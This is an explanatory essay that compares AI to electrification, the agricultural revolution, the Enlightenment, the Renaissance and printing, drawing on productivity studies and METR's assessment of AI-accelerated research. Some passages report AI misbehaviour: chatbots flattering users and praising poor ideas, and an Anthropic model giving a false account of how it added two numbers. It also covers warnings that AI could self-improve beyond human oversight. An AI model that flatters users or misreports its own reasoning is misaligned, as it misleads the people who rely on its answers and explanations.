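The motors worked well long before that. Changing the factories caused the delay. In a steam-powered mill, a single engine drove all the belts and shafts. Every shaft turned whenever any machine was running, and one breakdown could stop a whole floor. Owners built mills several storeys high to keep the machines near the engine, and made the buildings strong enough to carry the shafts.

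Most of the first owners to buy an electric motor kept this arrangement, replacing the steam engine with a big motor that turned the same shafts. They saved some coal but little else. Later owners gave a motor to each group of machines, and eventually to each machine. Once every machine had its own motor, they no longer needed the shafts and could put up light single-storey buildings, arrange the machines in the order of the work, move materials with overhead cranes, and switch off one machine while the others ran.

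Owners had little reason to scrap a sound mill, so many of these gains came only when firms built new plants. Electricity also had to become cheap, and engineers had to learn to design factories without shafts.

The gains appeared in the statistics in the 1920s. In American manufacturing, total factor productivity (output relative to labour and capital combined) grew about five percentage points a year faster in 1919–29 than in the previous decade. Growth sped up in thirteen of the fourteen main industry groups. David found that productivity growth tended to speed up more in industries that installed more motors, and that this relationship could statistically account for about half of the acceleration. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) attributes the surge to a new way of running factories that saved on buildings and equipment as well as labour.

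The evidence for this account is good but not conclusive. The correlation leaves half of the acceleration unexplained, and owners had another reason to reorganise because labour had become more expensive after immigration fell. *Computer and Dynamo*, a longer version of David's study, also warned against taking the comparison between electricity and computers too literally.

### Which steps could AI shorten?

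Someone who uses electrification to forecast the spread of AI is assuming that the slow steps will be slow again. Some probably will be.

| What held up electrification | Could AI shorten the same step today? |
|---|---|
| Engineers had to improve motors and generators. | Yes. AI already helps to improve AI. |
| Owners had to work out a new factory layout. | Largely. An AI agent can draft a new workflow and test parts of it in software. |
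| Utilities had to build power stations and lines. | A little. AI can help with plans and permits, but builders still have to install transformers and pour concrete. |
| Old mills had to wear out. | Hardly at all for ships, hospitals and factories. Office software wears out much sooner. |
| Workers and managers had to learn new jobs. | Partly. AI can teach people, and where it does the whole task nobody needs the training. |
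| People had to accept new rules and risks. | Not much. A long-term drug trial takes as long as the drug takes to work. |

How much the slow steps matter is a question of arithmetic. Let p be the share of the original time taken up by steps that AI can shorten, and let s be how many times faster it makes them. Then:

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − p + p/s)

If AI does half of the work instantly but can't speed up the rest, the whole job goes only twice as fast. Thomas Kwa used this reasoning to argue that AI companies' research may have sped up much less than their output of code, though he noted that others at METR disagree with him. Speeding up electrification tenfold would mean fitting forty years of change into four. AI would have to make nine-tenths of the process instantaneous, and the rest would have to fit into those four years.

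The formula treats the list of steps as fixed, which biases it against the fast forecast, because people find ways around slow steps. A new insurance company can organise itself around AI from the start and take customers from an old one that has not yet reorganised. New factories also bypassed the old mills, but they had to be built first, whereas AI reaches most offices through computers and networks they already have.

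One can also expect fast invention and slow diffusion. Dean Ball, who drafted much of the White House's AI Action Plan, told the 80,000 Hours podcast that the chance of superintelligence within twenty years is "upwards of 80%, maybe 90%". But he thinks replacing equipment will take a long time, and pointed out that some American nuclear submarines are not due to retire until the 2050s.

### What tenfold compression would mean

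Small differences in growth rates lead to enormous differences over time. If an economy grows by a fraction g each year, the number of years it takes to double is:

doubling time = ln 2 ÷ ln(1 + g)

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and the formula gives the number of years t for which (1 + g)^t = 2.

| Growth per year | Doubling time | Size after ten years | A comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 139 years | 5% larger | Roughly the growth of British output per worker from 1780 to 1840 |
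| 2% | 35 years | 22% larger | Roughly the long-run growth of American output per person |
| 30% | 2.6 years | About 14 times as large | The usual threshold for "explosive" growth of the world economy |

The 30% threshold comes from Tom Davidson, who set it in a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy and considered such growth plausible this century.

Hassabis's remark can also be expressed in growth rates. Using Crafts's corrected figure, British output per worker rose by 39% in the sixty years after 1780. The same rise in six years would take growth of about 5.6% a year. That would be extraordinary for a rich country, but China's output per person grew faster than that for three decades. So "ten times faster" on its own falls far short of explosive growth. If the rise is also ten times bigger, output per worker has to grow by 390% in six years, to almost five times its starting level. That takes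 30% a year, which is Davidson's threshold for explosive growth. Hassabis was presumably not doing this calculation, and people can measure the size of a revolution in other ways.

Even the milder forecast would be hard on institutions that run on a fixed timetable. At ten times the pace, a student who started a three-year course in the equivalent of 1780 would graduate in the equivalent of 1810. Retirement would also absorb far fewer of the job losses. If people work for forty years, about one in forty retires each year, so a trade that halves over forty years can shrink simply by hiring fewer beginners. If it halves over four years, only a tenth of its workers would retire in that time, and another four-tenths would have to leave in some other way.

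Britain must hold a general election at least every five years, so voters would get at least twelve in sixty years but possibly only one in six, and they might have to vote before the effects were clear. Lawmakers would have the same difficulty. Parliament passed its first effective factory act in 1833 and the ten-hour limit fourteen years later, in 1847. At ten times the pace, that gap would be about seventeen months. The European Union's AI Act took more than three years to go from proposal to entry into force, which is over half the length of an industrial revolution compressed from sixty years to six.

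British prime minister Andy Burnham has met the same problem. On 30 November 2026 he said he wanted the G20 countries to agree a compact on AI while Britain holds the group's presidency in 2027. The leaders don't meet until November of that year, and Burnham acknowledged that the world couldn't wait that long to act, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

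But a faster transition would also shorten the hardship. If wages lagged behind output for six years rather than the sixty of Engels' pause, most workers would live to see the recovery, and a government could afford to support them until then. This assumes that wages do recover, which speed doesn't guarantee.

### How fast is AI moving in late 2026?

The most detailed outside evidence on invention is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff worked for eleven weeks at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice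 as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

METR estimated that scores on Anthropic's combined index of benchmarks have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4, either because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

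Outsiders can't check the central conclusion, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this because the information could help other developers move faster. Models are also nearing the maximum scores on the benchmarks, which will therefore measure further progress less well.

A doubling of speed is far short of a tenfold increase, but the explosive forecast depends on whether the acceleration continues, and one measurement can't show that. A single increase in speed is consistent with both versions of the research loop described earlier. METR reported that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training entirely on its own, though researchers at Anthropic saw "signs of life". Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) highlights another finding, that there is no obvious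 obstacle to further acceleration over the next year. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

Older measurements also show rapid progress. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) restates an earlier finding that the length of task AI can complete doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. At that rate, the length more than triples each year, while the world economy grows by about 3%. The evidence is weakest for the longest tasks, because METR had timed people on only five of the thirty-one tasks that take eight hours or more. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* reports that models trained to reason step by step improved two to three times as fast as other models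 on three measures, but that a fourth measure showed no acceleration.

On 29 November 2026 the AI Security Institute (2026), the British government body that tests advanced AI, wrote to Burnham about the risks. In the letter, as quoted by The Straits Times, the institute warned that the prospect of AI improving itself without human involvement "has come a lot closer in recent months". It believed, though it was "highly uncertain", that AI's capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. It added that there was no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems. The institute's *Technical primer*, published the next day, said that progress could slow down as well as speed up.

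The letter raises a difficulty for Narayanan and Kapoor. They argue that factors such as regulators, cautious customers and organisations' reluctance to change slow diffusion. An AI company that uses its own model to do research faces few of these. It has the model before anyone else, its staff know how to use it, and they can see quickly whether an experiment worked. Diffusion may therefore be fastest in AI research, the industry that matters most to the forecast of explosive growth.

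Elsewhere the evidence is thinner. A more capable model doesn't immediately make people more productive. In a randomised trial that METR published in 2025, experienced programmers took 19% longer on tasks when they were allowed to use AI, though they believed it had made them faster. The trial is good evidence that benchmarks can mislead, but by the time of its *February 2026 progress report* (2026), less than a year later, METR had data suggesting that newer tools speed developers up.

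Counting users can also mislead. Alexander Bick and colleagues found that about 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, which is quick adoption compared with electric lighting. But most people used it rarely, so it assisted with only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours and changed how people worked only slightly.

Revenue may be a better measure of use, since it is hard to get people to keep paying for something they don't use. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculated that the revenue of leading AI companies (excluding Google's Gemini) grew 3.2 times in 2024 and 4.7 times in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of 8 times when he wrote in 2026. Electrification never grew that fast. But the latest rate can't last long unless the economy as a whole starts to grow explosively. Companies with $50 billion of combined revenue would reach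 $400 billion after one year of eightfold growth, $3.2 trillion after two and $25.6 trillion after three, which is close to the size of the American economy.

National productivity figures don't yet show which of the two forecasts is right. In 2026, Baily, Byrne and colleagues still called AI's effect on labour productivity uncertain. Weak figures wouldn't refute the fast forecast, because both sides expect the effects to start inside AI companies or a few other industries. They wouldn't confirm the slow forecast either, since electricity also looked disappointing in 1900.

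So the evidence supports rapid and probably accelerating invention, but is much less informative about diffusion. Narayanan and Kapoor can accept nearly all of it. Their view would look weaker if a field with strict rules and expensive equipment, such as medicine or electricity supply, reorganised around AI within a few years.

### A dispute about history

People who look at the same measurements disagree about what will happen next. In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) argue that this is because debates about AGI are largely debates about the history of technology. They call the two sides transformationalists and skeptics. Strong transformationalists, such as the inventor Ray Kurzweil, think radical change is inevitable, while weak ones, such as the philosopher Nick Bostrom, think it is likely. Weak skeptics also make long-range forecasts but use different curves. Strong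 skeptics see little value in forecasting so far ahead. Fisher and Severini include in this last group the economist Daron Acemoglu, who limited his forecast of AI's effects to ten years.

In their view, everyone in the debate has to answer three questions, at least implicitly: whether intelligence can exist outside biology, how far ahead it makes sense to predict, and whether innovation will speed up, continue steadily or stagnate. They think none of the answers can be proved scientifically. On the last question, they describe a race between innovations and bottlenecks. If innovations grow faster, each makes the next easier and growth runs away, but if bottlenecks grow faster, the result is stagnation.

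Their best example is a long argument between Kurzweil and Theodore Modis, a forecaster whose data Kurzweil used. Kurzweil sees continuing exponential growth, while Modis sees the middle of an S-curve, which looks exponential at first and then levels off. Kurzweil accepts that each technology follows an S-curve, but he thinks a new and steeper one always takes over. Both descriptions can fit a curve that is still rising.

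Neither method has a good record. In 1909 the American historian Henry Adams, starting from the growth of coal output, predicted that the pace of progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. In 2005 Modis fitted an S-curve to internet adoption and expected it to level off at about 72%, but adoption is now around 92% in the United States. Modis called his figure notional, but internet adoption is a case that suits S-curves, because it cannot exceed 100% of people.

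Fisher and Severini are right that technical knowledge alone can't settle how long a trend will last, but they go too far in treating the trajectory of innovation as beyond evidence. METR's assessment is direct evidence about whether innovations are outpacing bottlenecks, at least inside one company, and repeating it every six months would show whether the acceleration was growing or fading. Fisher and Severini's paper came out in January 2025, when nobody outside the companies had measured this.

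Fisher and Severini also make a political argument. Someone who thinks AGI is inevitable has a strong reason to build it first, and if enough powerful companies and governments reason this way, they may bring it about. This gives governments some room to choose, but it doesn't show that AGI is far off, because a race that began with a mistaken belief can still produce AGI.

### The agricultural revolution as a precedent

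Karnofsky's definition of transformative AI mentions the agricultural revolution as well as the Industrial Revolution, so both can serve as precedents. People began farming in the Middle East more than 10,000 years ago, and farming took some four thousand years to reach Britain. As a guide to how fast AI will spread, this supports the slow forecast even more than electrification does.

The economist Robin Hanson draws the opposite lesson from it. He estimated that the human economy doubled about every quarter of a million years when people hunted and gathered, about every thousand years once they farmed, and about every fifteen years in the industrial age. Each change of era multiplied the growth rate by between 60 and 250. If a third change did the same, the economy would double every three weeks to three months. But two jumps are very few to extrapolate from, and prehistoric growth rates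 are rough guesses based mainly on population. Hanson's calculation is therefore more useful as a warning against assuming that growth must stay near 2% than as a forecast.

Ball told 80,000 Hours that hunter-gatherers had been better off than early farmers, judging by nutrition, bone density and height. Farming made land valuable, the people who controlled the land gained power over everyone else, and the rest did backbreaking work. He thinks AI could have a structurally similar effect. Total output would rise a great deal, but AI would also do the new kinds of work that might have employed people. The income would go to those who owned AI companies or held some legal privilege, such as lawyers whom the courts still required to appear in person.

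Ball said that he was no expert and that scholars dispute this history, though he finds the evidence persuasive. (He spoke of "Neolithic" hunter-gatherers, but archaeologists use that word for the age of the first farmers.) The evidence for his view comes mainly from skeletons. In 1984 Mark Cohen and George Armelagos published a collection of studies from around the world, most of which found more signs of disease and poor nutrition after people took up farming. In 2022 Stephanie Marciniak and colleagues compared the skeletons of 167 prehistoric Europeans with their DNA. Relative to the height their genes predicted, the early farmers were almost four centimetres shorter than the people who lived before farming. The DNA comparison helps account for the possibility that the migrants who brought farming to much of Europe had inherited a different height.

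The main objection is that the people buried in a cemetery are not a fair sample of the living. James Wood and colleagues pointed out in 1992 that a disease takes time to mark the bones, so people who died of it quickly left healthy-looking skeletons, while those who survived for years left damaged ones. More damaged skeletons could therefore mean that people had become better at surviving illness. Average age at death is misleading too, because farmers had more children, and in a growing population a larger share of the dead are young. The timing also varies. Jay Stock and colleagues reported in 2023 that changes in body size differed between regions, and that people in parts of Europe grew larger after they took up dairying.

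The height evidence makes some decline in health likely in many places, but it can't show that early farmers were worse off in every way. Bones also reveal little about who owned the land. Some early farming villages show few signs of inequality, and powerful landowners came much later in many regions, so the loss of health and the loss of power that Ball links may have been separate events.

Farming probably kept people poor for so long because they turned extra food into extra children, until there was little more food per person than before. That mechanism is missing in rich countries today, where birth rates are low, but AI could introduce another. Companies can copy AI workers far faster than farmers could raise children, and if the copies compete with people for the same jobs, wages could fall while output soars. This is a stronger reason to take Ball's comparison seriously than the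 height of early farmers.

Even so, Ball opposes most current proposals to regulate AI. He told 80,000 Hours that "regulation invites path dependency", and he fears that governments will act before they understand the problem and lock in the kind of society they wanted to avoid. Others could argue from the same history that governments should act early. Once farming had allowed populations to grow, they could not return to hunting without starving, so the time to influence how people shared the land was near the beginning.

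## What do comparisons with the Enlightenment, the Renaissance and printing claim?

People who compare AI with the Enlightenment, the Renaissance or the printing press are usually talking about knowledge and whom people trust to have it. The history of printing overlaps with both periods. Johannes Gutenberg began printing with movable type in Mainz around 1450, in the middle of the Renaissance, and the philosophers of the eighteenth-century Enlightenment argued largely in print. But someone can accept one comparison and reject the other two.

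### Kissinger and the missing reasons

Henry Kissinger, the former US secretary of state, nearly skipped a conference session on AI but stayed when the speaker described a program that was teaching itself the board game Go. He explained why this alarmed him in his June 2018 Atlantic essay, *How the Enlightenment Ends*.

He wrote that printing had allowed the search for empirical knowledge to supplant religious doctrine, so that an Age of Reason gradually replaced an Age of Religion. People explained the world through religion in the Middle Ages, reason in the Enlightenment, history in the nineteenth century and ideology in the twentieth. AI may reach its goals without being able to explain, in terms people understand, why its choices are best. If societies rely on it anyway, they may lose the ability to interpret the world, and people who simply accept its results may stop thinking for themselves.

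Kissinger also thought the Enlightenment began with philosophical ideas that a new technology spread, whereas AI is a technology "in search of a guiding philosophy". He suggested a presidential commission of eminent thinkers to help develop a national vision.

He developed the argument with Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and the computer scientist Daniel Huttenlocher. Nye (2021), reviewing their book *The Age of AI*, took its main warning to be that AI will challenge the primacy of human reason. Their 2023 Wall Street Journal essay, *ChatGPT Heralds an Intellectual Revolution*, is more precise because it separates knowledge from understanding. They argued that Enlightenment science advanced in steps that people could test and teach, so knowledge and understanding grew together. A language model starts with a huge store of text and produces answers whose exact sources and reasons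 nobody can trace. They feared that people would come to obey an authority whose reasoning they couldn't follow, though they also expected AI and human reason together to discover more than human reason alone.

According to a review in the New York Journal of Books, *Genesis*, Kissinger's last book, written with Schmidt and Craig Mundie, raises the possibility of a "Dark Enlightenment", in which people give up traditional scientific methods and defer to AI much as they might to a god.

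Kissinger's history is too tidy, because Enlightenment science often produced results long before anyone could explain them. Isaac Newton's law of gravity predicted the motions of the planets, but he admitted that he could not say what caused gravity, and Leibniz complained that this made it an occult quality. James Lind showed in 1747 that citrus fruit cured scurvy, nearly two centuries before anyone isolated vitamin C. Kissinger's contrast with AI holds up better on whether other people can check the work. Newton published his calculations, and any ship's surgeon could repeat Lind's trial, but most people who use a commercial AI model can't repeat its training or inspect it.

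### What AI can now explain or prove

AI has become much better at showing that an answer is right than at reporting how it got there. Mathematics is the clearest case. Each step in a proof follows from earlier ones, and software called a proof assistant can check them all. A human or an AI writes the theorem and the proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a small program called the kernel accepts or rejects each step.

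For any whole number *n*, there is a larger prime. To prove this, we can multiply all the numbers from 1 to *n*, add 1, and pick a prime that divides the result. Dividing the result by any number from 2 to *n* leaves a remainder of 1, so the prime must be larger than *n*. Lean can check this argument without any information about who or what came up with it. A reader has to trust Lean's kernel and check that the formal statement means what its author intended, but need not trust the AI.

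In 2024 Google DeepMind's AlphaProof solved three problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad in Lean. AI systems have since begun to work on research problems. In September 2026 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told the UN Security Council that one of the company's internal models had solved the Navier–Stokes problem. The problem concerns the equations of fluid motion and has carried a million-dollar prize since 2000. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported the speech in detail in *OpenAI CEO奥尔特曼联合国演讲* (2026).

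So AI can now give reasons in mathematics, the field with the strictest standards for them, but knowing that something is true is still different from understanding why. Mathematicians argued about this difference after 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to check nearly two thousand cases in their proof that four colours are enough for any map. The long list of cases didn't explain why the theorem was true. William Thurston, a leading geometer, later observed that mathematicians were uneasy because they wanted that understanding, and that their unease had little to do with doubts about the theorem.

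Understanding can also catch up. Kissinger wondered whether people could learn the moves that the program AlphaGo had used to beat the best Go players, and it turned out that they could. Minkyu Shin and colleagues analysed more than 5.8 million moves made by professional players between 1950 and 2021, and found that people made better and more original decisions after superhuman programs appeared. In 2025 Lisa Schut and colleagues reported extracting unfamiliar chess concepts from AlphaZero, another program Kissinger wrote about, and teaching them to four grandmasters, who then solved more test positions.

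Models' explanations of their own workings are less reliable. In 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how one of the company's models added 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the size of the sum while another worked out the last digit. But when asked how it had done this, the model described the school method of adding the ones and carrying the 1. The wrong explanation hardly matters here, because anyone can check that the answer is 95. Kissinger's warning is strongest in cases such as a model advising a bank to refuse a loan. There is no proof that the applicant would have defaulted, and the stated reasons may be all the applicant has to argue with, so it matters a lot whether they are accurate.

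### The "new Enlightenment" and David Bell's objection

The futurist Peter Leyden thinks AI could start a new Enlightenment. In Freethink's *How AI could usher in The New Enlightenment*, he credits the first Enlightenment with six "mega-inventions": engines, fossil fuels, industrial production, financial capitalism, representative democracy and nation states. He expects AI, clean energy, bioengineering and new forms of capitalism, democracy and global governance to replace them. He matches 1680–1800 with 1980–2100 and divides each period into forty years of new technology, forty of economic change and forty of political change.

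The sequence doesn't fit the first period well. Parliament established its supremacy over the English crown in 1689, before Thomas Newcomen built his steam engine, so a major political change came at the start of Leyden's technological stage. Leyden also uses "Enlightenment" for almost everything important that happened in those years. On the podcast Keen On America, the Princeton historian David Bell describes the Enlightenment as an intellectual movement, centred in Paris, that ran roughly from the early eighteenth century to the French Revolution. Leyden may be right about AI, but he mostly forecasts changes in the economy and government, and we can learn little about those from a movement of philosophers.

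Others hope that AI will help individuals to think. Schmite (2026), in *Sapere Aude*, recalls a twelve-year-old in a Paris museum who asked an AI what the painter Delacroix was angry about, and says the answer made her want to know more. Schmite has spent a decade helping to build this technology, so he is not a neutral witness. His title, Latin for "dare to know", is the motto that Immanuel Kant gave the Enlightenment in 1784. In the same essay, Kant complained that people could conveniently avoid thinking by letting a book understand things for them, a pastor serve as their conscience and a doctor choose their diet.

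In a New York Times op-ed of 2 August 2025, listed in his *Recent Publications (2025-26)* as "A.I. is not a 21st Century Enlightenment", Bell argued that Enlightenment authors made their readers work. Montesquieu thought a writer should always leave readers something to do, and Voltaire claimed that the most useful books are those whose readers write half themselves. A chatbot, by contrast, follows the user's lead, answers only what the user asks and praises poor ideas. A former writing teacher argued in an essay for the technology publisher O'Reilly that books lead people through radically different kinds of thought, while AI gives them at best an average of what others have written.

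The designer Maggie Appleton agrees that chatbots flatter their users but blames how companies train them. Companies train models partly on people's ratings, and people rate flattering answers higher. She told Claude to act as a harsh professor and asked it what the men of the Enlightenment believed. It replied that the question was too broad and suggested narrower ones. Appleton concedes that few users will write such a prompt, so she wants companies to change how they train their models.

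Much of the evidence on whether chatbots weaken thinking is correlational. Appleton cites a survey of 319 knowledge workers in which people with more confidence in AI reported less critical thinking, but people who dislike checking things may find AI easier to trust. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues ran an experiment with nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey. Some practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot, some with a version that gave hints designed by teachers, and some with only their notes and textbooks. The ordinary chatbot raised practice scores by 48% and the tutoring version by 127%. In a later exam without AI, students who had used the ordinary chatbot did 17% worse than the textbook group, while the tutoring group did about as well as the textbook group. This supports Bell's complaint about the ordinary product and Appleton's view that the design is to blame, though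 even the better design didn't raise exam results.

### Mokyr's Industrial Enlightenment

The economic historian Joel Mokyr, who won half of the 2025 Nobel Prize in economics, gives a more exact account of how Enlightenment ideas contributed to growth. He uses the term "Industrial Enlightenment" for the part of the movement that tried to improve material life by gathering useful knowledge, making it easy to find and applying it to production.

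In his Nobel lecture, *The Past and Future of Innovation* (2025), Mokyr distinguishes propositional knowledge, which concerns how the world works, from prescriptive knowledge, which concerns how to make or do things. Each can increase the other. Evangelista Torricelli discovered atmospheric pressure in 1643, and Otto von Guericke then built a vacuum pump. Inventors used both ideas in the first steam engines. In Aventine's *Newsletter / Issue No. 49* (2025), Mokyr explained that the engines in turn led physicists such as Sadi Carnot to work out the science of heat. Rudolf Diesel used that science to design a better engine. Earlier societies had invented plenty, but they found it hard to keep improving their inventions because they didn't know why those inventions worked.

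Mara Squicciarini and Nico Voigtländer found some support for this in 2015. They counted subscribers to the *Encyclopédie*, the reference work of the French Enlightenment, in each French city. Cities with more subscribers per head grew faster after France began to industrialise, but not before. Something else, such as a rich merchant class, may explain both the subscriptions and the growth, though Squicciarini and Voigtländer tried to allow for this. Robert Allen, whose wage figures started the argument over Engels' pause, gives ideas a smaller role. He thinks British inventors replaced workers with machines because British wages were high and coal was cheap. A critic could also object that Britain industrialised first, even though the Enlightenment had its centre in Paris. Mokyr answers that Britain had more craftsmen with the skill to build and adapt new machines.

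If Mokyr is right, Kissinger was too quick to conclude that the Enlightenment was ending. Engineers ran steam engines for over a century before physicists fully explained them, and the effort to explain them helped create a new science. Studying why AI systems work may also lead to a new science, but only if people want the explanation. Mokyr told Aventine that most societies have had too much respect for old knowledge, and that Europe became unusual when its thinkers grew willing to say that Aristotle was wrong. If scientists deferred to AI as medieval scholars deferred to Aristotle, progress would slow, according to Mokyr's own theory.

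Mokyr is optimistic about AI. In his lecture he called it "a fabulous RA" (research assistant) and illustrated this with a glowing paragraph that ChatGPT had written in under twenty seconds. In a November 2026 episode of Chicago Booth Review's podcast *Capitalisn't*, he said that many innovations recombine existing ideas, which is easier when people can find out what is already known. He declined to tell Aventine how AI would change the world, saying that would be like asking Newcomen to foresee the effects of steam.

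Mokyr's main worry is that institutions won't improve along with technology. If they don't, he told Marketplace (2025), people who are likely to abuse power will get more of it. He said in his lecture that institutions had usually adapted in the past, but slowly. He compared the danger to evolution, where species can adapt to gradual change but a sudden shock may wipe them out. He still wants innovation to go faster, even though he suspects that investment in AI is a bubble, because ageing populations and climate change are urgent problems.

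### Altman's Renaissance and Koopman's reply

Altman told the Security Council on 23 September 2026 that humanity could choose between "a new Renaissance of creativity and discovery" and the "upheaval and disarray" of another Industrial Revolution. The White House's Action Plan had promised a renaissance and an industrial revolution together, but Altman presented them as alternatives. Earlier in the year, Demis Hassabis had predicted a "kind of new renaissance" that would follow a shakeout, according to Fortune (2026).

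Altman then asked for international standards for testing AI, judging its risks and keeping people in charge of it. According to 凤凰网, his reasons were that people could lose control of AI or that a few people could use it to gain too much power. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*, reports that he considered no level of catastrophic risk acceptable. The strength of these arguments does not depend on the Sistine Chapel analogy.

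In *Sam Altman says we need another Renaissance*, Christopher Koopman (2026), who runs the Abundance Institute, argues that Altman has the history backwards. The Renaissance depended on rich patrons, he says, who spent on their own palaces and churches and did little for everybody else. An English builder's daily wage bought less food in 1600 than in 1475. Lasting improvement came with the Industrial Revolution, which in his view gave ordinary people the freedom to innovate. Leonardo da Vinci drew flying machines at a prince's court, but the Wright brothers, two bicycle mechanics from Ohio, built one that flew. Koopman fears that the rules Altman wants would bring back patronage, with officials and established companies deciding what others may make.

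Koopman is right about the builder, whose real wage fell by roughly half in the best-known series of English wages, compiled by Henry Phelps Brown and Sheila Hopkins. But the fall had little to do with patrons. Wages were unusually high in 1475 because the Black Death and later plagues had made workers scarce, and England's population then roughly doubled by 1600.

Koopman's account of patronage is also too simple. One of his examples, Michelangelo's *David*, was commissioned in 1501 by Florence's cathedral board, not a prince, when the city was a republic. In 1504 the authorities put it in the main square, where anyone could see it. Koopman contrasts the original with the full-size cast that London's working people could visit from 1857. The Grand Duke of Tuscany gave that cast to Queen Victoria, who gave it to a state-run museum.

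Patrons could also help to spread knowledge. The economist Paul David argued that princes competed to employ famous scholars but couldn't judge advanced mathematics themselves, so they relied on a scholar's reputation among other scholars. This gave scholars a reason to publish. Galileo named the moons of Jupiter after the Medici in 1610 and got a post at their court, but the Medici could not save him from the Inquisition in 1633. If a few AI companies choose which scientists may use their best models, those scientists could be in a similar position. That possibility is a better reason to worry about patronage than what English builders paid for food.

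Koopman's account of the Industrial Revolution is as selective as Altman's account of the Renaissance. Most British working men couldn't vote until long after the Industrial Revolution, and James Watt persuaded Parliament to extend his steam engine patent to 1800, which helped him keep competitors out. Koopman writes that a third of English children died before the age of five around 1800, compared with about one in 200 now. But over one in five still died in 1900, and much of the later improvement came from vaccines and from sewers and clean water that public authorities provided. Altman leaves out the upheaval of the Renaissance. Foreign armies fought over Italy for much of the period from 1494 to 1559, and in 1529 Michelangelo was in charge of Florence's fortifications.

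Altman told the Council that standards must not lock in existing companies and should work for newcomers and for developers of open models. Koopman has good reason to doubt that this will be enough. If meeting a standard cost $5 million a year, a company that takes in $10 billion would spend 0.05% of its revenue on it, while one that takes in $10 million would spend half. Governments could exempt small developers or pay for the tests. Koopman's argument supports writing rules with that kind of care, but he doesn't show that having no rules would spread power more widely, since AI companies could become dominant without help from regulators.

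### What printing changed

The effects of printing are easier to measure. Eltjo Buringh and Jan Luiten van Zanden estimated in 2009 that scribes in Western Europe produced about 5 million manuscripts in the whole fifteenth century, while presses printed over 12 million books between 1454 and 1500. The price of books fell by about two-thirds in the same decades.

In 2011 the economist Jeremiah Dittmar compared European cities that had a printing press by 1500 with similar cities that did not. The two groups had grown at similar rates before printing arrived. Between 1500 and 1600, when the average city grew by 30%, having an early press was associated with 21 percentage points of extra growth. If a town of 10,000 without a press grew to 13,000, a similar town with one would have reached about 15,100. That is a difference of about 0.15% a year, too small for anyone at the time to notice.

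Printers might have chosen towns that were about to grow quickly anyway. To account for this, Dittmar used each town's distance from Mainz. The first printers came from Mainz and had kept their methods fairly secret, so towns nearer to it tended to get presses earlier for reasons that had little to do with their prospects. The estimated effect remained. But cities also grow by attracting people from elsewhere, so his result doesn't show that Europe as a whole became richer, and economists have found no clear effect of printing on income per person in that period.

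The local part of the result probably won't apply to AI. Books were heavy and expensive to transport, so it helped to live where printers worked, but people can use the same chatbot in Lagos and San Francisco on the day of its release.

### Who made printed books reliable?

Kissinger assumed that print itself made modern science possible. The historian Elizabeth Eisenstein made the best case for this in *The Printing Press as an Agent of Change* (1979). Each scribe who copied a table of star positions could add mistakes. A printer produced hundreds of identical copies, so scholars in different cities could discuss the same page, report errors and have them corrected in the next edition. Eisenstein called this property fixity. In her account, the astronomer Tycho Brahe made progress partly because he could compare printed tables from rival theories side by side.

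Adrian Johns replied in *The Nature of the Book* (1998) that early printed books were often unreliable. Printers pirated each other's work, changed texts and put false names on title pages. Brahe set up his own press and paper mill to control what appeared under his name. In 1712 Newton and Edmond Halley published the astronomer John Flamsteed's observations against his wishes, and Flamsteed later burned about three hundred of the four hundred copies. Johns argues that readers came to trust print because printers, booksellers and learned societies worked for generations to make it trustworthy.

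Eisenstein answered in 2002 that Johns had underrated how much print differed from copying by hand. They were partly talking about different things, since a press could make copies identical without making their contents true. In 1631 the king's printers in London published a Bible that left the word "not" out of the commandment against adultery. Everyone could see the printed error, which helped the authorities find and destroy the copies, but this depended on the authorities caring about the error.

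AI output is less fixed than a printed page. In *Making sense of the AI revolution* (Engelsberg Ideas), Iskander Rehman points out that the press copied what people had written, while AI can generate new content. Kissinger and his co-authors also note that a chatbot may answer the same question differently on different days. Two readers may therefore receive different mistakes, and neither can look up a list of corrections. But a company can correct a model for all its users at once, which no printer could do with books already sold. If Johns is right, reliable AI will depend heavily on people outside the model who check it and have something to lose when it is wrong. It took well over a century to build such arrangements for print.

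### Religious war and censorship

Rehman also recalls the harm that followed printing. Printed propaganda helped inflame the religious wars of the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries, and scholars complained that they had too much to read. In 2014 the economist Jared Rubin found that cities with a press by 1500 were at least 29 percentage points more likely to be Protestant in 1600. Like Dittmar, he used distance from Mainz to separate the effect of the press from the effects of a city's other advantages.

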